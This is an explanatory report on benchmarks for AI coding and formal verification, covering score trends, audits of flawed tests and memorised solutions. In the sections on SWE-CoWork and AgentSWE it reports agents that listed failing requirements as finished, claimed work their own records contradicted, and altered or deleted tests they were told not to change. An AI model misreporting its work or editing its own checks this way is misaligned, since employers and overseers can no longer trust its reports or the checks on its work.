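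*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. It repeatedly takes the last digit of what remains and appends it to the result. Starting with 123, the remaining part and the result go from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. The proof that the function is correct relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at every step. In this case, the invariant is that continuing from the current pair of values leads to the right answer. The proof shows that this holds at the start and that each step preserves it, so the result must be right when no digits remain, whatever the starting number was. The full proof also deals with negative numbers and with results too large to store.

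VeriContest, the benchmark in their title, has about a thousand contest problems in the programming language Rust. Its creators scored GPT-5.5 on each part of the job, with one attempt per problem:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92.2% |
| Write the specification | 48.3% |
| Write the proof, given the program and specification | 14.0% |
| Do all three from the description | 5.3% |

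Proof-writing has improved much since then. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 statements needed for the 1,007 problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The proofs were in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The agents could make up to 40 official attempts per proof and see the error messages, so the result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 14%. But when the researchers gave Opus 5.5 the benchmark's own version of the task, with up to ten attempts, it proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, 18 of them on the first attempt.

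Anyone can run Lean's checker on the proofs from Serbanuta and colleagues, so there is little reason to doubt them even though the team makes the verifier it tested. Other results support the same conclusion. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score for a single model on DafnyBench, which asks models to complete proofs in the verification language Dafny, rose from about 68% to about 89%.

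DafnyBench and this part of VeriContest supply both the program and the specification. *P³* (2026) lists Verina and Clever as requiring the model to write the specification, the program and the proof. A high score for proofs alone does not mean that a model can turn an ordinary request into verified software.

The specification is now the main risk. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least zero. The verifier correctly reports that a program returning 0 every time satisfies this specification, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

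A model may also omit the important part of the specification. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what their output should be. For those programs, the verifier had checked more basic properties, such as whether the program would finish running. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a separately defined specification, though a program can contain a meaningful requirement without one.

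Vempaty and colleagues built a system that required every verified program to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, between 11% and 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, the system produced a working verified program from the description in 7.8% of attempts. It used Opus 4.7, so the newest models can probably do better.

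Proofs also don't cover anything missing from the specification, such as speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When the researchers translated these programs into Python and ran them on the contest tests, 6 passed, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. Security proofs have the same limitation, because a proof can show that a program never reveals private data only if somebody has defined which data is private.

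Checking a specification still takes tests or a human reader. VeriContest tests whether each specification accepts correct outputs and rejects altered ones. A single altered output would expose the bad specification in the example above, since it would accept 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7. A person could also spot the error by reading one line, which is usually much easier than reading the whole program.

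## Results on changes to real projects, and the errors found in those benchmarks

Much of a programmer's paid work is changing existing software. The best-known benchmarks for this work, SWE-bench and its successors, take their tasks from the histories of real projects. In 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench. By 2026, the best scores on two of its successors were about 80%. But audits have found serious flaws in at least a sixth of one successor's tasks and about 30% of the other's.

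### One task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects for *SWE-bench*. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request posted on the project's page) and changed the project's tests. They ran the tests before and after the developers' fix and dropped any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

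One task comes from Django, the web framework. When a programmer defines a data field with a fixed list of options, Django adds a method that returns the readable name of the chosen option. For a field called `size`, the method is `get_size_display()`. The issue was that Django's method overwrote any version the programmer had written.

The agent receives the issue text and a copy of the repository from before the fix. Nobody tells it where the mistake is. The average SWE-bench issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests.

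*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent solved the Django task. The agent listed the files and searched the data-models folder for method names of this form, which led it to two files. The first contained the line that adds the generated method to a class even if the class already has one. The agent read the second to see how the generated method works, then changed the first so that Django checks for an existing method before adding its own. This took 37 actions.

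The agent never sees the tests that decide its grade. A fail-to-pass test for this task could define a class with its own display method and check that Django doesn't replace it. Regression tests check that everything else still works. An agent could resolve the complaint by stopping Django from generating these methods, but that would break every website that uses them, and regression tests should catch it. The median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests.

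The software around the agent also has to prevent shortcuts. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark, using a simple loop in which the model can run commands and edit files but has no internet access. Epoch AI also deletes the project's history from after the issue, because that history contains the human solution.

The Django fix is simple, and most of the work is finding where to make it, as is common when changing existing software. Unlike a contest statement, the description comes from a user with a problem, who was not trying to write a complete specification. This makes the task more realistic, but incomplete descriptions also caused many of the flaws found later.

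Like contest problems, SWE-bench tasks have already been solved and come with tests. The original developers' changes necessarily pass, because the tests come from the same pull requests. Their success doesn't show how often another competent programmer would pass, and the benchmark has no human score to compare with models' scores.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The best model in the first evaluation by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program chose files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote its change in a single pass rather than working as an agent. With one common setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. But finding the right files was not the only difficulty, because Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when the researchers supplied the files that the developers had edited.

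Letting models search and edit for themselves helped a good deal. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-agent, an early agent from 2024, solved 12.5% of the tasks.

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified. Three software developers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fairly tested. The best score reached 74.9% in 2025 and 80.9% about six months later, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The rise from 2% to 81% overstates the progress somewhat, because the review removed many tasks that were unclear or impossible. Many of the remaining tasks are also small, with 161 needing changes to only one or two lines by Deng and colleagues' count.

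SWE-Bench Pro is meant to be harder. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences make companies less likely to train on their code. People also wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, specified the names that the tests expect. This should keep the tests from rejecting some correct solutions, but working out these details is normally part of a programmer's job. The benchmark SWE-CoWork instead uses assignments with incomplete requirements.

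On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of this increase may have come from better harnesses and looser limits. Deng and colleagues already report 43.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41.8% for GPT-5, both available in autumn 2025.

Scores on private code were much lower. Deng and colleagues bought code from startups and made 276 unpublished tasks from it. GPT-5 solved 15.7% of these, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 17.8%. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating company code. Another possible reason is that the models had seen the public projects in training. More recently, Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on private company code, at 38.8%. That benchmark has only ten tasks, so the figure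 is very uncertain, but it suggests that scores near 80% do not carry over to every company's software.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, scores on Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

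They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In about 49 of these, the tests passed only solutions written in a particular way. In about 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven or so had other problems.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is an example of the first kind. A user wanted Pylint's diagrams to show the types written in the code. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. An agent could produce perfect diagrams with a function called something else and still fail, because the tests would stop with an import error before checking any diagram.

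The second kind of flaw appears in a task from SymPy, the mathematics library. One of its functions finds every number x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. The task description reports only this error. The developers' pull request fixed two other issues, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, so an agent that fixes only the described error will fail.

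The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, the highest achievable score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scored 80.9% would then have solved about 97% of the sound tasks, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement.

Some models solved tasks that should have been almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. One was a Django task whose tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1. It had evidently learned this from the project's published documentation or code.

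The whole benchmark probably contains more than 82 flawed tasks, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. Overly strict tests should be rarer among those tasks, but tests that check too little could easily be more common, since they make a task easier to pass.

### How much the models remember

The `edit_only` example is a case of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task in Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, its tests and the developers' fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to output details that could only have come from its training data, and could change its approach after each answer. One model judged how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed the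 details.

All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a few words from a Django issue about login. It named the correct file and method and wrote the condition that the developers had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and the code below it that the developers had deleted.
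- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It gave details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers.

OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact fix, but the model put the two new lines too early in the method. With the developers' fix, Django checks a second place for the username and stops only if it is missing there too. GPT-5.2's version would stop before that check, so some valid logins would fail. Remembering most of a fix gives a model a big advantage, but the resulting program may still not work.

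These examples also don't show how many points the models gained from memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to measure this by disguising the repositories. They renamed files, classes and functions consistently throughout each project, so `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the issues, reordered the functions within files and rewrote some of the code near the mistake without changing what it did. A model that solves tasks only by reading and reasoning should do about as well on the disguised version as on the original.

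| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, the new names accounted for most of the drop, while rewording the issues made little or no difference. In the Django task about display methods, the agent still found the same fix but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

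A disguised project may simply be harder to understand, because names like `QuerySet` help anyone who knows databases. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation but is not very strong evidence. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 tasks with the disguise, and chance could hide a difference of four or five.

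Memory therefore probably raised these models' scores on Verified by several points, and perhaps by more than ten for some, but most of their successes did not depend on it. The four models were fairly small or old by late 2026, so the effect on the newest models could be larger or smaller.

After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other companies to use SWE-Bench Pro. It had found some contamination in Pro too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

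### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious ones. Agents then investigated these, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed all 286 tasks.

The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and no longer recommends using Pro. It describes four main flaws: tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit something the tests require, descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour, and tests that check too little.

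The best score is hard to reconcile with these numbers, because 80.3% of 731 tasks is about 587 passes, which is more than the number of sound tasks.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes on broken tasks | at least 56 | at least 105 |

These are minimums because they assume the model solved every sound task. For each sound task it failed, it must have passed one more broken task.

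Some of these passes have an innocent explanation, since tests that check too little are easy to pass, but that can't explain all of them. The engineers judged overly lenient tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%, or about 30. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, at least 36 of its passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the review's, were on tasks whose main flaw should have made a correct solution more likely to fail. On these tasks, the model must have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the project's conventions or remembered it.

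A good guess is sometimes a sign of skill, because a programmer who knows a project well can often predict what its maintainers would name a function. But a model that passes a flawed task may have guessed this way or remembered the answer. The task does not show which, so the pass is weak evidence of either.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task after either audit, so outsiders can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. He adds that the companies already knew about some of the problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score on Pro with a footnote about evidence of memorisation.

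Pro's tests had drawn earlier warnings too. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, *swe bench pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported on 100 randomly chosen tasks that its writer had examined with Claude's help. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both of the task's tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature.

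Another task, from a project called flipt, has an incorrect test. The test checks an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, but the test requires the operator to return false. The developers later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark still contains the old test, so an agent that follows the instructions correctly will fail.

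### Why the flaws both lower and raise scores

The benchmarks reject some correct solutions, which lowers the measured score, and accept some incorrect ones, which raises it. Researchers have tried to estimate both kinds of error for Verified.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that are too strict. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail those tests. On tasks that human reviews and agent results had already classified, the two models together flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified and 258 of the 731 in Pro.

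One of the flagged tasks involves a Django form field for choosing a date that crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. The issue specifies only that the field should not crash, but the test also requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would prevent the crash but fail the test.

The 30 highest-ranked agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so this gap alone doesn't show that the tests are unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, checked that the original buggy code still failed them, and regraded 2,186 changes that had failed before. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. Counting all the passing changes as correct would raise each agent's score by 33 to 60 tasks, or about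 7 to 12 percentage points.

That is an upper bound, because looser tests also let through some wrong changes. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed changes passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers read a few changes from each, and in four of the five tasks, those changes fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one.

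Errors in the other direction are about as large. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score by almost 17 points. Given corrections of these sizes, an agent that scores 80% could have a true success rate anywhere from the low 60s to about 90%. The errors probably partly cancel out, but nobody has regraded the same agents with tests that are both complete and fair.

Either correction also changes the agents' ranking. Loosening the tests would move 28 of the top 30 agents, some by up to ten places. A lead of two or three points on Verified is therefore no reason to choose one agent over another.

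Tests that are too strict hurt some models more than others. An agent can pass the Pylint task because it remembers the name `get_annotation`, while an equally good solution that uses a different name fails. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found signs of this on another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. Groups of tests that depended on an unstated name or file location failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups that did not. Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking much the same, but within individual projects the tests had favoured agents that reproduced the developers' names.

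Such flaws are avoidable. Ding examined four more benchmarks and found this problem in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or from summaries written by a language model. Almost none of the tasks had it when people had screened them or written them to match their tests.

### Newer benchmarks

OpenAI now recommends benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a recent example, DeepSWE, which has 113 new tasks in 91 open-source repositories. The reference solutions are also new and were never added to the public projects, so a model is less likely to have seen them. GPT-6.1 Sol reportedly scored 75.2% on a version of this benchmark. This suggests that the high scores on Verified and Pro did not come mainly from memorized solutions, and that current models can make most changes of this kind.

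Scores are lower when the grader also considers code quality. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted across criteria that include design, and a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero, so they are not comparable with the share of tasks that pass tests. They come closer to measuring whether maintainers would accept a change, which the evaluation organisation METR has studied directly.

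### Changes that have to agree across projects

All the tasks described so far involve a single repository. Companies often divide their software among several, and a change to one may require a matching change to another. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects 171 such tasks from public projects in 13 programming languages. All but six involve two repositories.

One task involves oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which passes web traffic to other programs. Renewing a user's login session put several cookies (small pieces of data websites use to recognise a visitor) on one line of the response, and the login failed. To fix this, oauth2-proxy has to keep the cookies as a list, and Higress has to send each one separately. If only one project changes, either the two use different formats or the cookies are still sent incorrectly.

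To check that both changes were necessary, the researchers ran the fail-to-pass tests on all four combinations of the old and new versions of the two repositories. They kept a task only if the tests passed with both changes and failed when either was missing.

They then tested five models in the same simple harness, with one attempt per task.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average steps | Average cost |
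|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.5% | 33 | $0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.6% | 153 | $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.3% | 29 | $0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 45.0% | 182 | $0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 43.9% | 142 | $0.34 |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved 100 of the 171 tasks. The evaluation left out more expensive models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which might do better. Each attempt cost 35 cents, which is tiny compared with a programmer's wages, so an employer's main concern is how to handle the 41% of attempts that fail.

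The models failed most often because their changes did not fit together. For example, one project sent data in a format the other was not written to accept. Chen, Shi and colleagues attribute 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and 41.2% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's mainly to this problem. A programmer who tested the two projects together would probably notice many such mismatches.

However, coordination seems to be only part of the difficulty. The researchers also split the two-repository tasks into 330 smaller tasks that each required changing only one side. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.5% of these, just 6 percentage points more than when it had to change both. If success on one side were independent of success on the other, we would expect it to solve only about 42% of the full tasks. The model tends to solve both sides of a task or neither, which suggests that many of these tasks are hard for it even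 without coordination.

The larger changes also contribute to CrossSWE's difficulty. More than half of its reference solutions edit over ten files, compared with 6% in SWE-Bench Pro. The tasks come from public pull requests, so their tests may have some of the same flaws as those in Verified and Pro, although the researchers rewrote the task descriptions to state the required behaviour and checked them against the tests.

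In another way, CrossSWE is easier than the work it imitates, because the agents received only the repositories that were part of the task. A programmer at a company may first have to discover that a second project is affected. *WideSWE* (2026) describes a similar benchmark that also tests whether agents can work out how far a change needs to extend.

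## Whole assignments with incomplete requirements

The benchmarks for changing existing software give the agent a written description of the problem. A programmer in a company may get only a short message from a manager and have to find out the rest from colleagues, old documents and the code. In a November 2026 evaluation on such assignments, the two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Agents have done much better at rebuilding whole programs when they could check exactly what the software should do.

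### From a written issue to an assignment

Suppose a hotel wants its booking site to pay refunds. A written issue would include the rule, for example that guests who cancel at least two days ahead get their money back. With a whole assignment, the programmer might be told only that the site needs refunds, and would have to find out that the finance department must approve large ones and that the company's policy document is two years out of date. None of this is hard to program, but a programmer who doesn't find it out will write the wrong software.

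Even the right person to ask may answer only half of a question, or promise to reply later and forget, and two colleagues may contradict each other. The programmer has to keep track of which questions are still open, and remember at the end of the job what somebody mentioned at the beginning. Agents don't have to do this work on SWE-Bench Pro, because people wrote out a list of requirements for each of its tasks.

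### Why partial credit and complete delivery diverge

Graders can score an assignment by the share of its tests that pass, which gives partial credit, or by complete delivery, which requires every check to pass. The two scores can differ widely. If an agent meets each of n requirements independently with probability q, it meets a share q of them on average but meets all of them with probability q^n. With ten requirements and a 90% chance of meeting each one, the agent meets 90% of them on average but delivers everything only about 35% of the time.

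| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 5 met | All of 10 met | All of 20 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If an assignment has ten independent requirements, an agent would need to meet each one about 99% of the time to finish nine assignments in ten. Going from 63% to 90% on single requirements is a large improvement in skill, but an agent at 90% would still leave most ten-part assignments unfinished.

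Real requirements are not independent. If a programmer misunderstands who is entitled to a refund, the payment page, the confirmation email and the monthly accounts may all be wrong. When failures cluster like this, the same number of failures affects fewer assignments, so more assignments are complete. Code for a new requirement can also break one that was already met. Some requirements are much harder than others, and if every assignment contains one that agents almost always miss, the average score can be high while almost no assignments are complete.

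If each assignment has ten requirements and a model meets 90% of them on average, the share of assignments it completes in full could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 0% if every assignment misses exactly one requirement, and 90% if nine assignments in ten are perfect and the tenth meets no requirements.

Counting only complete delivery as success is harsh, because a customer who receives nine of ten features can ask for the missing one. But someone has to notice that it is missing, and an employer who has replaced the programmer may have nobody to do that.

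### SWE-CoWork

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 development assignments, each in a different open-source project. The agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and each know only part of what the agent needs to know. It starts with a brief handoff message, gathers the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, and changes the software. Hidden tests then grade the result.

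Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the handoff message averages a little over 200 words, about as long as a typical SWE-bench issue, but that six colleagues on average hold the important requirements. The agent can also search a project board, old versions of documents, chats and past changes to the code. It has eight hours and finishes by writing a note on what it has done. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, compared with 107 changed lines across about four files in SWE-Bench Pro.

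| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The other eight models completed at most one assignment each. Some of them did little to obtain the missing requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, typically sent no messages to its colleagues and obtained just under 2% of the requirements they held.

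The size of the changes probably explains only part of the low completion rate. Each task in CrossSWE needs coordinated changes to more than one repository, but the description states the required behaviour, and the best model solved 58% of the tasks.

When Claude Opus 5.5 first asked about an item on the project board, it went to the colleague responsible 93% of the time, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, one reason was poor follow-up. Colleagues asked the agent to wait 450 times, and in 153 of those cases it never came back to the question. A programmer would normally write the question down and ask again, and software could keep such a list for an agent, so this weakness looks fixable.

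### What complete requirements changed

Xuan's team also tested how much the missing requirements mattered by giving GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, so neither had to ask for anything. Both models' pass rates on the fail-to-pass tests rose by about 16 percentage points, to nearly 79% for GPT-6 Astra. But neither model completed any more assignments, with GPT-6 Astra still finishing 8 of 101.

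This is surprising even considering that an assignment is complete only if it meets every requirement. With eight independent requirements per assignment, a rise from 63% to 79% in the pass rate for each would lift the completion rate from about 2.5% to 15%. The extra passes must have been mostly in assignments that still failed another requirement.

In the detailed analysis of Claude Opus 5.5, the researchers could trace some of the failed tests to a requirement. In 56% of these, the agent knew the requirement but implemented it incorrectly or incompletely. In 49 runs, the agent stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. The researchers call the links they found between behaviour and results exploratory, and they used GPT-6 Astra to classify the agents' behaviour, so the exact shares are uncertain.

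Faulty tests could also lower the completion rate. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and found many tests that required something the description left out. One such test is enough to make an assignment impossible to complete. If one test in a hundred were faulty and each assignment had 50 tests, only about 60% of assignments could be completed. Faulty tests probably don't account for most of the failures, though, since GPT-6 Astra still failed about a fifth of the new tests even when given the requirements.

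### Finished work that is not finished

Claude Opus 5.5's final notes listed 826 requirements as completed, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Xuan gives the percentage without naming a model, but Cornelißen attributes it to Opus 5.5 alone, so the figure may not apply to other agents.

This may be a worse problem for an employer than the low completion rate. When a programmer reports that three features work and a fourth does not, the manager knows what remains to be done, but when a note wrongly lists all four as finished, somebody has to check every one.

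The failed tests don't show why the notes were wrong. The agent may have reported success in good faith because its own tests, based on the same misunderstanding, had passed. But *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, reports less excusable mistakes. The coding agents claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted the claim, and they delivered software that looked complete when read but did not work.

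SWE-CoWork agents also sometimes broke explicit instructions. The instructions for 94 assignments prohibited changes to existing tests, but agents altered or deleted test code in 15 of them. Some of these edits may have been attempts to keep the tests current, since programmers often update old tests when they change what a program does. But a company might have good reasons for such a rule, and an agent that ignores it removes one of the few checks on its own work.

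### Taking over a project midway

A new programmer often inherits a project along with months of messages in which the customer changed some requirements and dropped others. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Take It from Here*, tested whether agents could take over such projects. They collected the records of 44 real projects, which had an average of 181 messages and a maximum of 1,075. For 37 requests from seven of the projects, they could also reconstruct the project as it stood at the time and test the result.

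The agent received the earlier messages, the new request and the project files. A request counted as delivered only if the project could still be built, the requested change worked and the project still met the earlier requirements that remained valid. GPT-6 Astra did best, delivering 4 of 37 requests (10.81%). The six combinations of model and harness averaged 4.95%.

To find out whether the long history was the problem, Wang and colleagues removed the messages unrelated to the request, which cut the average history from 187 messages to about nine. The average delivery rate fell to 2.70%, or 6 successes in 222 attempts instead of 11. The fall may be due to chance, but there is no sign that shorter histories helped.

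They then replaced the history with a correct statement of the requirements as they stood after the new request.

| Check (average of six combinations) | Full history | Correct requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Project can be built | 58.6% | 96.4% |
| Earlier requirements still hold | 51.4% | 91.0% |
| Requested change works | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| All three | 5.0% | 8.1% |

With correct requirements, the agents almost stopped breaking things, but they still rarely made the change the customer had asked for. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that agents keep assumptions from the existing code or edit only part of what needs to change.

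The tests may also check details missing from the requirements the agents received. The researchers confirmed that each original project failed the test for the requested change, but this doesn't show that every correct version would pass. The 9% success rate with correct requirements is so far below the scores on SWE-bench and its successors that some doubt about the tests seems reasonable.

Agents also had only 30 minutes and one attempt per request, and no customer to ask. Because there were just 37 requests, a model that scored 4 could easily have a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 25%. The study is better evidence that agents have difficulty taking over projects than it is of how often they fail.

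A separate exercise shows one cause more clearly. The researchers asked models to list the requirements that would apply after each new request. In 312 cases with enough information to proceed, no model produced a completely correct list. In one circuit board design project, the customer asked for the battery connector to move to the back. Claude Opus 5.5 first listed the existing layout requirements correctly, including eight mounting holes of a given size. Its updated list omitted all the layout requirements, although the customer had not withdrawn them.

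### Asking a client before starting

The results are much better when a single client knows all the requirements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* from freelance jobs on Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request for new software and can ask a simulated client any number of questions before it starts building, but none afterward.

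GPT-6 Astra passed all the acceptance tests on 67 of the 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. All nine models completed at least 39 tasks.

To measure the value of asking, Li and colleagues ran two of the weaker models under three conditions.

| Model | Tasks completed without asking | After questioning the client | With complete requirements |
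|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The scores without questions greatly understate how well both models can program. With complete requirements, they did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra did when it had to ask questions. On jobs like these, a customer might gain as much from writing a clear specification as from paying for a stronger model.

Li and colleagues also checked whether agents had understood what the client told them. After the conversation, a separate copy of the agent answered 512 questions about the requirements, about five per task. The copy that wrote the software never saw these questions, so it could not get hints from them. A model's software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the model had answered the question about it correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when it had answered incorrectly.

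If a task counts as complete only when every requirement is met, an agent that met each of five independent requirements 90% of the time would complete 59% of its tasks, which is close to what the better models achieved. The same agent would score much lower on an assignment with several times as many requirements.

SWE-Clar also makes the requirements fairly easy to find out. The simulated client knows them all and always replies, and a second model checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. In SWE-CoWork, the agent has to find several people, some of whom delay answering. This may be why complete requirements raised completion so much in SWE-Clar but not at all in SWE-CoWork. In the smaller jobs, missing information was often the agent's only obstacle.

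The $4,000 refers to the original jobs, and the benchmark versions are simpler, so finishing one is not the same as earning $4,000. Li and colleagues left out jobs that depended heavily on visual design, replaced outside services with local imitations and supplied starter files. GPT-6 Astra helped write the tasks, tests and reference solutions, which may have given it an advantage.

The tests are better than most, though. Li and colleagues confirmed that each set of tests accepted a second correct program written differently and rejected a program designed to break a requirement. These checks make it less likely that the tests failed agents for harmless differences.

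SWE-Clar does not test whether an agent can adjust to requirements that arrive late, as a freelancer can. In the original conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the client's first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. The rest came later, possibly after the freelancer had begun work.

### Rebuilding a program that the agent can run

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, removes almost all uncertainty about requirements. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It has the program's documentation and some of the tests, and it can run the original any number of times with any input. For example, it can run the original on an empty file to see how the program should handle one.

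The 25 programs include compression tools, interpreters for programming languages and software for biologists. A task counts as solved only if the new version produces exactly the same output as the original on every test. Each task has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the agent never sees about a third of them. The agent has no internet access, and the grading computer does not contain the original program, so the new version can't call it.

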